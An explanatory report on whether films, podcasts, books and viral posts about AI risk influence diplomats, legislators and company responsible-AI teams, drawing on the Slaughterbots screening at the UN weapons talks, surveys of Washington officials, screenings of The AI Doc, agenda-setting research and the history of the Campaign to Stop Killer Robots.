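# How public media about AI risk influence policymakers and responsible-AI teams

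## What are public AI-risk media, and what would it mean for them to influence policy?

AI-risk media are films, podcasts, books, videos, essays and scenarios that present dangers from artificial intelligence to a general audience. Their makers often also want to reach the people who negotiate treaties, write laws or decide what an AI company releases. On 13 November 2017, delegates from 86 countries were in Geneva for the first session of a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, held a briefing on the margins of the session. There Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, screened *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film of under eight minutes about small killer drones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, had produced it. According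 to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), the campaign's own account of the meetings, the briefing also offered open letters from more than 250 Australian and Canadian AI and robotics experts, two new studies of autonomy in weapons, a legal briefing note and a handout of frequently asked questions.

The institute released it to the public the same day, as Cussins (2017) announced in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*. Russell plainly had officials in mind too. He complained to Gizmodo that "government ministers and military lawyers are stuck in the 1950s", debating whether a machine can ever be truly autonomous while the technology moved ahead.

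Makers of AI-risk media try to reach three professional audiences, and success means something different with each. Diplomats negotiate on instructions from their government, so even if the media persuade them, they still have to convince their ministry. Officials and legislators can change policy more directly, though they learn much of what they know about technical subjects from the staff who read, brief and draft for them. Responsible-AI teams are company staff who assess and reduce the harms of their employer's AI systems. They have influence through what they test for and what they advise their managers to change or delay.

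### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN papers use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. At an August 2026 press briefing recorded in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls*, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross gave almost the same definition and added that such weapons already exist. The boundary of the category is harder to define, and states agreed on a working description only in September 2026. In the UN transcript of that session, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A weapon counts as autonomous if its operators specify only a class of target and the system determines which objects in that class to attack.

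The forum for this work is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, including blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. The parties meet every year and hold a review conference every five years. At the December 2016 review conference, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Non-governmental organisations may attend as observers, according to UNODA's *Meetings and Documents*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, but only states may submit working papers. Films therefore usually reach delegates through side events, which are talks, panels or screenings held alongside official meetings.

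The parties decide by consensus, which here means that no state objects. In a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011), Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, looked for the origin of this rule and found surprisingly little basis for it. Neither the treaty's article on new protocols nor the rules of procedure contains the word "consensus". The treaty requires parties to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states had adopted the convention by consensus. Caughley argued that the parties could settle lesser questions by vote. In practice they have kept to consensus, and the expert group's mandate requires it both to conduct its work and to adopt its report that way.

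Any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), so a proposal with 127 supporters and one determined opponent fails. A party can even veto a discussion. In 2021, Russia and Cuba blocked a widely supported Irish proposal for informal consultations on incendiary weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2021). At the November 2026 review conference, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia opposed the word "negotiate" until "elaborate" replaced it at about 3:30 on the last morning. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the account is specific about wording and times. It also repeats talk among delegates that the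 head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

This rule makes it harder to judge the influence of media by the outcome of a conference, because a film could persuade nearly every delegation without changing that outcome. A failed conference therefore doesn't prove that the film persuaded nobody.

### Five steps of influence

People who say a film "influenced policy" may mean any of five things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

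The least demanding sense of influence is exposure, meaning that the official saw the film, heard the podcast or read the book. Eighty-six countries took part in the Geneva session, but the screening was an optional side event, so we can't tell from that figure how many delegations attended it. An attendance list or a survey asking officials what they had watched would establish exposure.

Attention means that officials then spend time on the subject, for example by raising it in speeches, asking questions about it or putting it on the programme of a hearing. The natural way to test for this is to count how often they do so before and after a work appears. Every October, states speak on disarmament in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Wareham counts 16 states that mentioned killer robots in 2013, 23 in 2014, 32 in 2015, 36 in 2016 and 34 in 2017. *Slaughterbots* came out in November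 2017, so it had no part in that rise. Anyone who credits the film with bringing the subject to diplomats' attention has to explain what it added to the attention they were already giving it.

Framing is presenting a problem so that some features, causes and remedies stand out. At the 2017 session, Israel cited the "futuristic nature" of autonomous weapons as a reason to go slowly. Russell, appearing at the end of the film, warned that the technology already existed and that time to act was running out. Both were describing the same weapons, but their framings make different remedies seem sensible. To test whether the film affected framing, a researcher compares officials' texts from before and after the screening and looks for something specific to the film. The phrase "killer robots" would not count as evidence, because Cuba had used it in a statement to the General Assembly committee three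 weeks before the screening.

A change of belief is a change in what a person thinks is true, likely or urgent. An official can watch a film, discuss it for a week and still think the danger is remote. Researchers can test for a change of belief by measuring opinions before and after the film, ideally with a comparison group that watched something else and with officials as participants, since they may not respond as the public does.

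The last step is a decision, such as a government changing its position, a legislature passing a bill or a company holding back a product. The temptation to read too much into dates is strongest here. Brazil and Iraq first called for a ban on autonomous weapons on the Monday of the screening, and Uganda followed that Friday, bringing the campaign's count of such states to 22. These dates don't establish that the screening caused the calls. Brazil and Iraq spoke in the morning's debate, governments usually clear such statements at home beforehand, and the campaign had spent most of 2017 intensifying its lobbying in capitals. Attributing a decision to a film, podcast or book means showing that the decision was due to it and would otherwise have been different. That requires dated drafts, instructions or correspondence showing when the position changed, and a serious look at rival causes.

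### How an issue gets onto a political agenda

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems people attend to, not what they decide about them. The idea goes back to Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who in 1972 published a study of 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters to name the main issues and compared their answers with the issues the news media had emphasised. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. This correlation does not rule out that editors were following their readers, but later studies in many countries found the same pattern.

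Media coverage is less able to shift politicians' attention than voters'. A citizen can take an interest in an issue without giving anything up, but a minister who takes one up has to move staff, time and money away from something else, while rivals compete for the same space on the agenda. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) reviewed 19 studies of whether news coverage moves political agendas. Almost half reported a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any.

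Much of the disagreement came from differences in what researchers measured. Studies that found strong effects had looked at symbolic agendas, such as the topics of a president's speeches and press releases, while studies of legislation or spending found weaker effects or none. Walgrave and Van Aelst concluded that the media's power depends on conditions, and they proposed a model of those conditions but did not test it. Coverage should matter more when people cannot observe the problem for themselves, when the issue is new and politicians have no settled position, and when reports point to a clear remedy. It should matter less when responsibility is diffuse. Autonomous weapons in 2017 largely met the favourable conditions, since few people had seen one, many governments had no firm view, and the campaign offered a single remedy, a ban. However, responsibility was spread across more than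 a hundred states.

This research is about news coverage, mostly in the United States, and should be applied cautiously to a single film or podcast. Walgrave and Van Aelst cite the German researcher Christiane Eilders, who argued that media have a strong political effect only when outlets focus on the same issue, frame it similarly and keep covering it. One film cannot do that alone, but it can prompt news coverage, which may reach officials who never watch the film.

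Politicians often respond less to coverage than to the effect they assume it has on the public. A legislator who thinks a documentary has alarmed voters may call a hearing without having seen it or believing its claims. The five steps therefore do not form a fixed sequence, and later steps can happen even when an earlier one is missing.

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with Washington insiders, explains when policies can pass. It describes three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, conditions come to be seen as problems, often after a disaster or a shift in some statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop and discard proposals, frequently for years before anyone asks for them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance of organised interests.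 Occasionally the three meet, and a "policy window" opens in which a prepared proposal can pass. Windows close quickly, so advocates keep their solutions ready. In Geneva in 2017, the problem had advocates and the solution had a precedent in the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, but political support was missing because Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even a politically binding measure. A film can make a problem vivid, but it has much less influence on whether a military power wants to be bound.

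Kingdon thought the media had little independent power. In his interviews, cases in which the media had affected the government's agenda were fairly rare, and journalists mostly reported what was already under way.

### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence about AI-risk media differ greatly in how well they show that a film, podcast or book caused something. They are ordered here from weakest to strongest.

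Audience figures are the weakest evidence of influence. Views, downloads and sales give a rough upper limit on how many people saw or read a work directly, and a film that nobody watched can be ruled out. They do not show whether any of the viewers was an official, whether they watched to the end, or what they thought of it.

Makers' own claims add details about intentions, dates and venues that nobody else may have recorded, but makers are also interested parties. Wareham judges that *Slaughterbots* was "central in generating a slew of media coverage" during the Geneva meetings, in a report that thanks the donors who paid for the campaign's presence there. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, likewise credits the film with vast coverage and with discussions at major think tanks. Both may well be right, but their claims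 concern attention, mostly in the press, and neither source reports a changed belief or decision.

Testimony from officials is better evidence, because they are the people whose views may have been influenced. An official who names a film has very probably seen it, or at least knows of it. But people tend to remember the causes of their decisions as simpler than they were, guests at a screening may praise the film out of politeness, and a politician may cite a well-known film to explain a position adopted for other reasons. Public praise also takes little effort, so it belongs to the symbolic agenda, where media effects are easiest to find.

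Interviews and observation by a researcher are stronger still. The researcher can put the same questions to many officials, including those who were unmoved, ask what else was going on, and check the answers against documents. This is the best available method for tracing decisions, but access is limited. An observer in Geneva can record who objected to a word, but the reason may lie in a ministry that outsiders can't visit. Interviews also can't establish what would have happened without the film.

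Experiments come closest to doing that. A researcher randomly assigns people to watch a film or something else, and any systematic difference afterwards is due to the film. No other method is as good for measuring effects on beliefs. But the participants are usually members of the public who watch because they were asked to and answer questions soon afterwards, so the results don't measure policy decisions such as votes or treaty positions. In a rare experiment that included policymakers, Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues (1983) found that those who saw a television report on fraud in home health care rated the problem as more important and action as more urgent. Policy did change afterwards, but the researchers traced the change to journalists and government staff who had worked together on the issue, not to the shift in opinion that the broadcast had produced.

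## How do podcasts, films and books get in front of diplomats and officials?

Makers of AI-risk media have more influence over whether officials encounter their work than over any other part of the process. Some officials find a film or podcast on their own, at home or on the way to work. More often, someone else arranges it. For example, a campaign books a room beside a treaty meeting, an advocate leaves a summary with a legislator's staff, or a producer invites an official to be a guest. Officials also hear about works from journalists who ask them to comment and constituents who write in. Reporters can photograph a legislator at a screening, which makes attendance much easier to check than private listening, for which there is no public record.

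### What officials watch and listen to for themselves

Surveys of officials' habits are the obvious place to look for what they watch and listen to privately. Penta Group, a Washington consultancy, runs one every year. In 2026 it questioned 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff across Congress, the administration and the agencies, and Axios published the results in *AI use surges among policymakers*. The main finding concerned chatbots, with 27% saying that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. The most common uses were reading up on an issue (42%), drafting or editing documents such as memos (40%) and brainstorming (34%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% against 57%).

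Axios published no figures for podcasts, films, books or television, so the survey doesn't show how many federal officials follow AI-risk media. In the podcast episode *Reputation, Regulation and Relationships*, Penta describes the 2025 edition as a survey of "hundreds" of senior policymakers. If the 2026 sample was several times larger, some of the ten-point rise may come from differences in who answered.

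The chatbot figure suggests an indirect route. Language models learn from public text, including film reviews and reporting on books, so an official who asks one about autonomous weapons may get an answer shaped by works the official has never seen or read. This is plausible, but Penta's published figures don't measure it.

Another 2026 survey, conducted by the polling company Victory Phones among "Washington insiders", did ask about podcasts. According to Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026), half of the respondents said that podcasts rival or exceed traditional media in influence, and 36% called podcasts their main source of information while commuting. The first figure measures opinion about podcasts' general influence, which people can hold without listening to any. The second comes closer to measuring exposure, but it covers podcasts on every subject. "Insiders" is also a loose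 category. Victory Phones' president, Dave Dishaw, spoke of learning how "policymakers and political professionals" get their information, and many political professionals work outside government.

A third survey, Avoq's *2026 media habits report* (2026), covers policymakers, advocates and political professionals. Avoq found that Democrats, Republicans and MAGA insiders increasingly use different platforms for news and opinion, and that LinkedIn is one of the few they share. A podcast popular with one party's staff may therefore be almost unknown to the other's, which makes it harder to reach both with one programme.

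### Podcasts on autonomous weapons and AI policy

The Future of Life Institute, which produced *Slaughterbots*, has also made podcast episodes about autonomous weapons. In its 2018 episode *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, the host, Ariel Conn, interviewed former Pentagon adviser Paul Scharre, AI professor Toby Walsh, and Richard Moyes, who founded the organisation Article 36 and coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Mary Wareham and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch explained the UN process, and the ethicist Peter Asaro covered law and morality. Wareham, Docherty and Asaro belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Conn said on air that she personally supported a ban.

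Scharre's interview contains the kind of detail that an official drafting a rule would need. While at the Pentagon, he had helped write guidance for developers on which weapons they could build, and he found it hard to turn a principle such as "humans should decide the targets" into specifications. He compared a missile that searches for one minute within a kilometre with a weapon that searches for eight hours across 1,000 kilometres. He argued that a person controls what the missile hits, but that the other weapon is different in kind and a rule has to draw a line between them. Scharre had just published a book on the subject, *Army of None*, and the podcast let him make its argument again. The institute addressed its appeal to listeners who work with AI rather than to officials, asking them to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The British MP Alex Sobel had already signed,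 but the episode can't have prompted him to, because Conn mentioned his signature when she introduced it.

Conn recorded another episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, inside the UN in Geneva during a meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts. She spoke to a physician, a lawyer and two human rights specialists, who all argued for a ban. The physician, Emilia Javorsky, had founded Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons and had just co-written an editorial on the subject in a medical journal. Conn wanted listeners to say which arguments convinced them most, and Javorsky had begun running focus groups with the same aim, so the episode was partly a test of the campaign's message. Recording in the same building as the delegates did not by itself bring the episode to their attention.

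In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell and Kallenborn, a drone-swarm specialist, talked for over 90 minutes about escalation, assassination and whether swarms could become weapons of mass destruction. They also discussed a proposal to ban only small weapons designed to attack people, rather than a general ban. The institute linked the episode to an online feedback form, which might have shown who was listening, but it published no responses there.

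The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) makes the *Responsible A.I. for peace podcast*, a ten-episode series funded by the European Union. Charles Ovink of UNODA presents it with Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most of it concerns the misuse of civilian AI, though autonomous weapons come up when Brendan Schulman of the robotics company Boston Dynamics explains how the firm tries to keep customers from arming its robots. Other guests include Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of large language models, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In the final episode, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University discusses why universities should teach future AI practitioners about the technology's effects on society. Judging by its guests and subjects,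 the podcast seems to be more a way for officials to reach people who build AI than for campaigners to reach officials.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, appeared in the fifth episode to discuss what the UN could do about AI's risks to peace and security. He had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018. A guest appearance is unusually good evidence of exposure, because the official has certainly heard the host's questions and has probably prepared for them. But it is evidence about only one person, and producers tend to invite people who, like Gill, already work on the subject.

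The third podcast is *The AI Policy Podcast*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Gregory Allen promises an episode every two weeks, but they often come out more frequently, with ten between 10 February and 16 April 2026. Several followed the news closely. On 25 February Allen discussed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and on 24 March he discussed the Trump administration's national AI framework and a chip-smuggling indictment. Other episodes covered Russian military AI and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and guests came from Google DeepMind and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The podcast is more a specialist programme than a warning to the general public. Officials are more likely to listen because its subjects are close to what a congressional aide or defence official has to follow, but CSIS publishes no audience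 figures with the episodes to confirm this.

UNODA doesn't publish any either. The only figure available for any of these programmes is a count of 44 plays on Zencastr, one of the platforms that carry the episode recorded in Geneva. Other platforms may account for many more plays, but even a total across all of them wouldn't show who listened.

### Screenings and side events

A screening partly solves this problem, because the people in the room can see who else is there. In Geneva, screenings are usually side events, like the one where Russell showed *Slaughterbots*. The organisers know that any delegate who comes probably works on the subject, which a general release can't guarantee. But attendance is optional, so the delegates who come are likely to be already interested, and those whose governments oppose a treaty have less reason to spend their lunch break there.

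*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* shows how a cinema documentary approaches officials in Washington. Daniel Roher, the director of *Navalny*, made it with Charlie Tyrell. He began work when he was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would inherit. He interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI threatens humanity's survival, critics of present-day AI such as Bender and Timnit Gebru, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that the audience at the Sundance premiere on 27 January reacted with something between a laugh and a gasp when OpenAI's Sam Altman told Roher on screen that he wasn't scared and was expecting a child in March. Roher had not been reassured, and told Democracy Now! that October, "I'm really scared" (*The AI Doc*, 2026).

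Focus Features opened *The AI Doc* (2026) in American cinemas on 27 March, according to the company's announcement. The 104-minute film took about $1.3 million at the box office. It later went to the streaming service Peacock, where officials could watch it privately.

On the film's opening night, the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that educates the public about advanced AI, hosted a showing at a cinema in Georgetown, a couple of miles from the White House. The alliance's *Screening of THE AI DOC* advertised a discussion afterwards. The speakers were all advocates: Riki Parikh, the alliance's policy director; Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode and appears in the film; and Joe Allen of Humans First. The alliance advertised no legislator as a speaker or guest, and no known public report places a member of Congress at any screening of the film.

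Reporters notice when legislators watch a documentary. In May 2024, members of both parties and both chambers hosted Sheryl Sandberg, a former Facebook executive, for a Capitol screening of her film about sexual violence in the 7 October attacks. Nearly two dozen lawmakers came, including the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, according to Jewish Insider's *Sheryl Sandberg screens 10/7 sexual violence documentary on Capitol Hill* (2024). In November 2025, five House members watched *The Age of Disclosure*, a documentary about unidentified aerial phenomena. Blumenthal and Kean covered that screening for the New York Times in *A film about unidentified phenomena gets a congressional audience*, and a photograph shows Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, at the table with the director.

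Given these cases, the lack of reports of legislators at *The AI Doc* is some evidence that few or none went to a public showing. If two dozen had gone, a reporter would probably have written about it. Both of the other films also had practical advantages, since the organisers showed them on Capitol Hill and members themselves hosted Sandberg. The Georgetown showing was across town on a Friday evening, when many members have already left for their districts. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about their staff, whom reporters seldom name and who may have as much to do with what a member thinks about AI.

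Siskind and Gormely (2026) recommended the film to congressional staff, writing in *The One Movie You Have to See*, "If you are a Congressional staffer, you need to see it." They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and published the article on 25 May, two months after the film's release. By then they evidently thought that many staffers still hadn't seen it. Their recommendation wasn't wholly independent, because the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founders appear in the film, counts the foundation among its allies.

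On 16 April, less than three weeks after the film opened, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics. One member asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. The news report that Rep. Dave Min republished as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members' worries about what Anthropic had disclosed of its Mythos model, but nobody in it mentions the documentary. Someone there may have seen it without saying so.

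Organisers can also show a film at an event that professionals already plan to attend. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) opened its symposium on responsible AI on 30 March with *Look Up Now: AI and the Future of Humanity*, a film series from 2023. It set aside two hours for the screening and a discussion with the filmmaker, followed by a reception (NFHA, *Special Red Carpet Film Screening*, 2026). People at such an event have already chosen to spend time on AI's harms, so organisers reach a relevant audience but probably change few minds about whether the subject is important.

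### Advocates who visit legislative staff

Campaigners can visit officials in their offices instead of waiting for them to attend a film screening. One advocate for AI safety held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 and later published an account of them. He found that most of the people he knew in AI governance had never spoken to a congressional staffer. The staff he met were curious, and he thought Congress had few settled opinions about AI. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, ideally something short that already looked like a bill. Halfway through, he began bringing a printed page that introduced his organisation and summarised its proposals, and he wished he had done so from the start. He openly mentioned the possibility of people losing control of superintelligent AI, but usually as part of a longer list of dangers.

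He thought his results were modest, mostly getting staff to think about the subject more and moving it up their offices' lists of AI priorities. He reasoned that a staffer might have a hundred things on such a list, so simply exposing them to an idea repeatedly helped. Somebody who had worked on AI policy in Washington since 2018 replied that the other items on the list have advocates too, and that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. If so, an advocate who leaves a meeting encouraged may have mistaken politeness for interest. Both agreed that relationships mattered, and the critic valued them more than repeated exposure. Neither account measures the effect of a film or book, but together they suggest that one sent to an office competes with everything else there, and that the staff want to know what they should do in response.

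Length is the main obstacle for books. The same critic suggested taking a well-regarded online introduction to superintelligence, working out why it succeeds with lay readers, and writing a much shorter page for officials. He had persuaded both his parents to take AI safety seriously by asking them to read a single chapter of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, but a busy legislative aide won't do that favour for a stranger. Officials are therefore likely to encounter a book through a summary or a conversation with its author, and an aide may know its argument without having opened it.

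Advocates have also held demonstrations where members of Congress work. On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, held an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building, where visitors could try advanced AI systems and question the researchers who had brought them. The group calls the event unprecedented in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025). A demonstration has an advantage over a film because a sceptical aide can ask the system to do something else and see what happens.

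### News coverage of the warning

The clearest recent case of a warning reaching legislators through the news began with a post on X. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. The day after Coxon's post, Luna, the Republican who had watched the film about unidentified phenomena, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

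Solender's reporting helped produce the reaction it described. Several members gave their views to Axios, and a request for comment makes legislators think about a warning at least long enough to answer, even if they reject it. One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Axios that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a new select committee on AI, arguing that it would be a waste for staff to learn the subject in depth if a committee could do the work for them.

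Coxon's post may be a poor model for filmmakers. He had worked at the company he was criticising and had given up his equity in it. Legislators may have responded to that history, which a documentary director can't supply, as much as to anything in the text.

### Pressure from constituents

Members of Congress also hear about AI-risk media from voters. Two days after Coxon's post, a user named Mariah put an open letter on Resistbot, a service that sends messages to elected officials. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* repeats the warning, cites the post's more than 70 million views, and asks Congress to stop relying on voluntary rules. It had gathered 1,577 signatures, or about one for every 44,000 views. These are only part of the public response, since many people who saw the post will have written separately or signed something else. If each signature produced a message to one House member and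 the signers were spread evenly across the country, each member would have received three or four. An office would hardly notice so few unless they came with other letters on the same subject.

The people behind *The AI Doc* tried to use its release to involve viewers in AI policy. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page offers a discussion guide and invites viewers to join a campaign called the Human Movement, which the group describes as a way for ordinary people to get "a seat at the table". The campaign's seven principles include testing products before release and agreeing limits on AI between countries. The group doesn't say how many viewers signed up or contacted a legislator. Other campaigns have relied on journalism. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, which asks people to phone Congress, cites news stories in which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI warn about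 their own technology.

### What 70 million views reveal about 400 delegates

Even a huge audience figure is weak evidence that officials saw a post. Coxon's post had 70 million views. If each view came from a different person, which is a generous assumption, roughly 0.85% of the world's 8.2 billion people saw it. Suppose a meeting on autonomous weapons has 400 delegates, about three for each of the 128 parties to the CCW. If delegates see such posts at the same rate as everyone else, we would expect between three and four of them to have seen this one (400 × 0.0085 = 3.4).

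Delegates work on arms control and follow the news in English, so they are much more likely than average to come across a warning about AI. If they are 20 times as likely, the expected number rises to about 68. If they are 100 times as likely, it rises to about 340, which is most of the delegates. The estimate depends almost entirely on this multiplier, which can't be worked out from the view count.

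The total number of views doesn't show whether any of the 400 delegates saw the post. If all of them had, they would account for one view in 175,000, and the total would still be "over 70 million" without them. Real counts are even less precise, because one person can view the same thing several times, and scrolling straight past a post can count as a view. The same reasoning applies to *Slaughterbots*, which also has tens of millions of views.

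The numbers for *The AI Doc* are smaller, but the difficulty is the same. It sold $1.3 million in tickets at about $11 each, which means roughly 120,000 admissions, or one for every 2,800 or so Americans. If the 535 members of Congress had gone at the average rate, the expected number who saw it would be about 0.2. The true figure could easily be higher, because many people in Washington have a professional interest in the subject and box-office receipts don't count viewers on Peacock.

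A small total can also mislead, by making an episode's reach among delegates seem negligible. If five of the Geneva episode's 44 plays on Zencastr came from delegates, it reached more delegates than a post with 70 million views would at the average rate.

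## Did science fiction help or hinder the campaign against "killer robots"?

*The Terminator* was nearly thirty years old when states first met to discuss autonomous weapons, in May 2014, and even delegates who had never seen it would have known its image of a killer robot from newspapers. The filmmakers had no treaty in mind, but campaigners who wanted one had to decide what to do about that image.

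Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied how campaigners handled the problem. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (*Perspectives on Politics*, 2016), she interviewed leading advocates and spent two years observing the campaign. Scholars of international relations had often asserted that popular culture affects global policy, but had rarely tested this by watching people work on a policy.

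Carpenter calls the study a plausibility probe, a political science term for a preliminary check that an idea fits one case well enough to be worth testing on others. The label is accurate because a single campaign can't show how often fiction has such effects, and there was no otherwise identical campaign without Hollywood robots to compare it with. Carpenter also used "constitutive" theories, which concern how stories supply the ideas and words people bring to a problem. In the terms used earlier, this influence is closer to framing than to a decision.

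### Why disarmament groups stayed away

Journalists were already using *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to explain military robots in 2007, when scientists began to warn about them. In 2008 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told reporters that he saw no way for an autonomous robot to tell combatants from non-combatants, as the laws of war require. In 2009 he and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers.

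The committee asked established disarmament organisations for help, and they refused. Carpenter explained in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for the political science site Good Authority, that they feared people would treat the issue as science fiction, or critics would accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. So the films at first hindered the campaign, because fear of ridicule kept away the groups that knew how to turn legal arguments like the scientists' into treaties.

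This is probably the study's best-supported finding, because the advocates were describing their own decision and had little to gain from admitting to it. They may also have had other reasons. Survivors of landmines and cluster bombs could speak to delegates, but nobody could yet produce a victim of a fully autonomous weapon. Workload may also have played a part, though advocates looking back might remember the embarrassment better.

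The delay lasted until 2012. Article 36, a British group that specialises in weapons and humanitarian law, was the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban. According to Carpenter, the earliest NGO statement on the subject shows how much its writers still feared ridicule. "Some may dismiss the development of autonomous military robots as 'science fiction'", they wrote, then pointed to deployed systems that already needed less and less human decision-making. That October, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, Sharkey's committee and three other organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition.

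On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. Its two main arguments were that machines would lack the human qualities that help to restrain killing in war, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the harm they caused, which would weaken the law's power to deter (Human Rights Watch, 2012). A coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013.

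### Naming the films in order to leave them behind

The name looks odd for organisations that had been so afraid of science fiction. According to Carpenter, they chose it because reporters would bring up the films whatever the campaign called itself. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared the choice to advice from *Game of Thrones* about wearing an insult as armour. He thought that if campaigners never mentioned science fiction, everyone in the room would be thinking about it anyway, so it was better to mention it and then move on to the real world.

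Campaigners tried to distance the issue from science fiction, an effort they called "de-science-fictionalizing". Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told Carpenter that they had explained in their first press release that "we're not talking about the Terminator". The logo showed gears and crosshairs, and the mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Campaigners then turned to law and existing weapons. The group Article 36, for example, compared autonomous weapons with munitions that go off when their sensors detect something nearby, and argued that such weapons can rarely be used in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Delegates could discuss this old disarmament argument without imagining a robot.

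The campaign couldn't control how the press portrayed its launch. Human Rights Watch (2013) published a photograph from the launch, captioned as showing its researcher Bonnie Docherty with a "friendly robot". *UN talks take aim at 'killer robots'* (Fowler, 2014), a news story on the first UN meeting, used a photograph from the same launch, but what may well have been the same machine was captioned as a mock "killer robot".

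Carpenter also overstates how far campaigners kept away from films. The 2014 article says that, apart from the name, they generally avoided science-fiction metaphors, and that editors were responsible for the sensational headlines on their opinion pieces. The point about headlines is fair for newspapers. When Horowitz and Scharre (2014) recommended their own Politico article in *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?*, they apologised for its headline and noted that authors don't choose them. But Carpenter's 2016 bibliography lists two pieces by Wareham titled *Robocop Hits the Right Messages* and *Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots*. They appeared on the websites of the campaign and Human Rights Watch, with no outside editor involved, and the second came out six days before the UN meeting. Campaigners had planned to mention the films and then move on,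 so this isn't hypocrisy, but they were still mentioning them more than a year after the launch.

### More attention, and some jokes between opponents

Once the campaign existed, the films helped it get noticed. The news agency Agence France-Presse repeatedly referred to them in its coverage. Smith (2012), in *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, began a report on *Losing Humanity* with "Hollywood-style robots". The agency called the weapons "Terminator-style" in *Rights group launches campaign to ban ‘killer robots’* (2013), and Fowler opened with armies of "Terminator-like warriors". The Wall Street Journal announced Judgment Day for killer robots at the UN and printed a still from *Robocop*.

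Carpenter also cites downloads of *Losing Humanity* as evidence of interest in it. A download is better evidence than a glance at a headline, since the person wanted the document. But it doesn't show whether the words "killer robots" attracted that person, because nobody published the same 50 pages under a duller title for comparison.

Officials began to pay attention. Between 30 May and 15 November 2013, 44 states spoke publicly about the weapons for the first time. On 15 November, less than a year after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the parties to the CCW agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the following May. According to Wareham's account of that meeting, 87 countries took part, which UN staff called a record turnout. The French ambassador who chaired it remarked on the "unusual" amount of press coverage. The Dutch delegation said that no disarmament issue had ever generated so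 much interest so quickly, and credited non-governmental organisations. Switzerland called the campaign's work a "crucial precursor" to the meeting.

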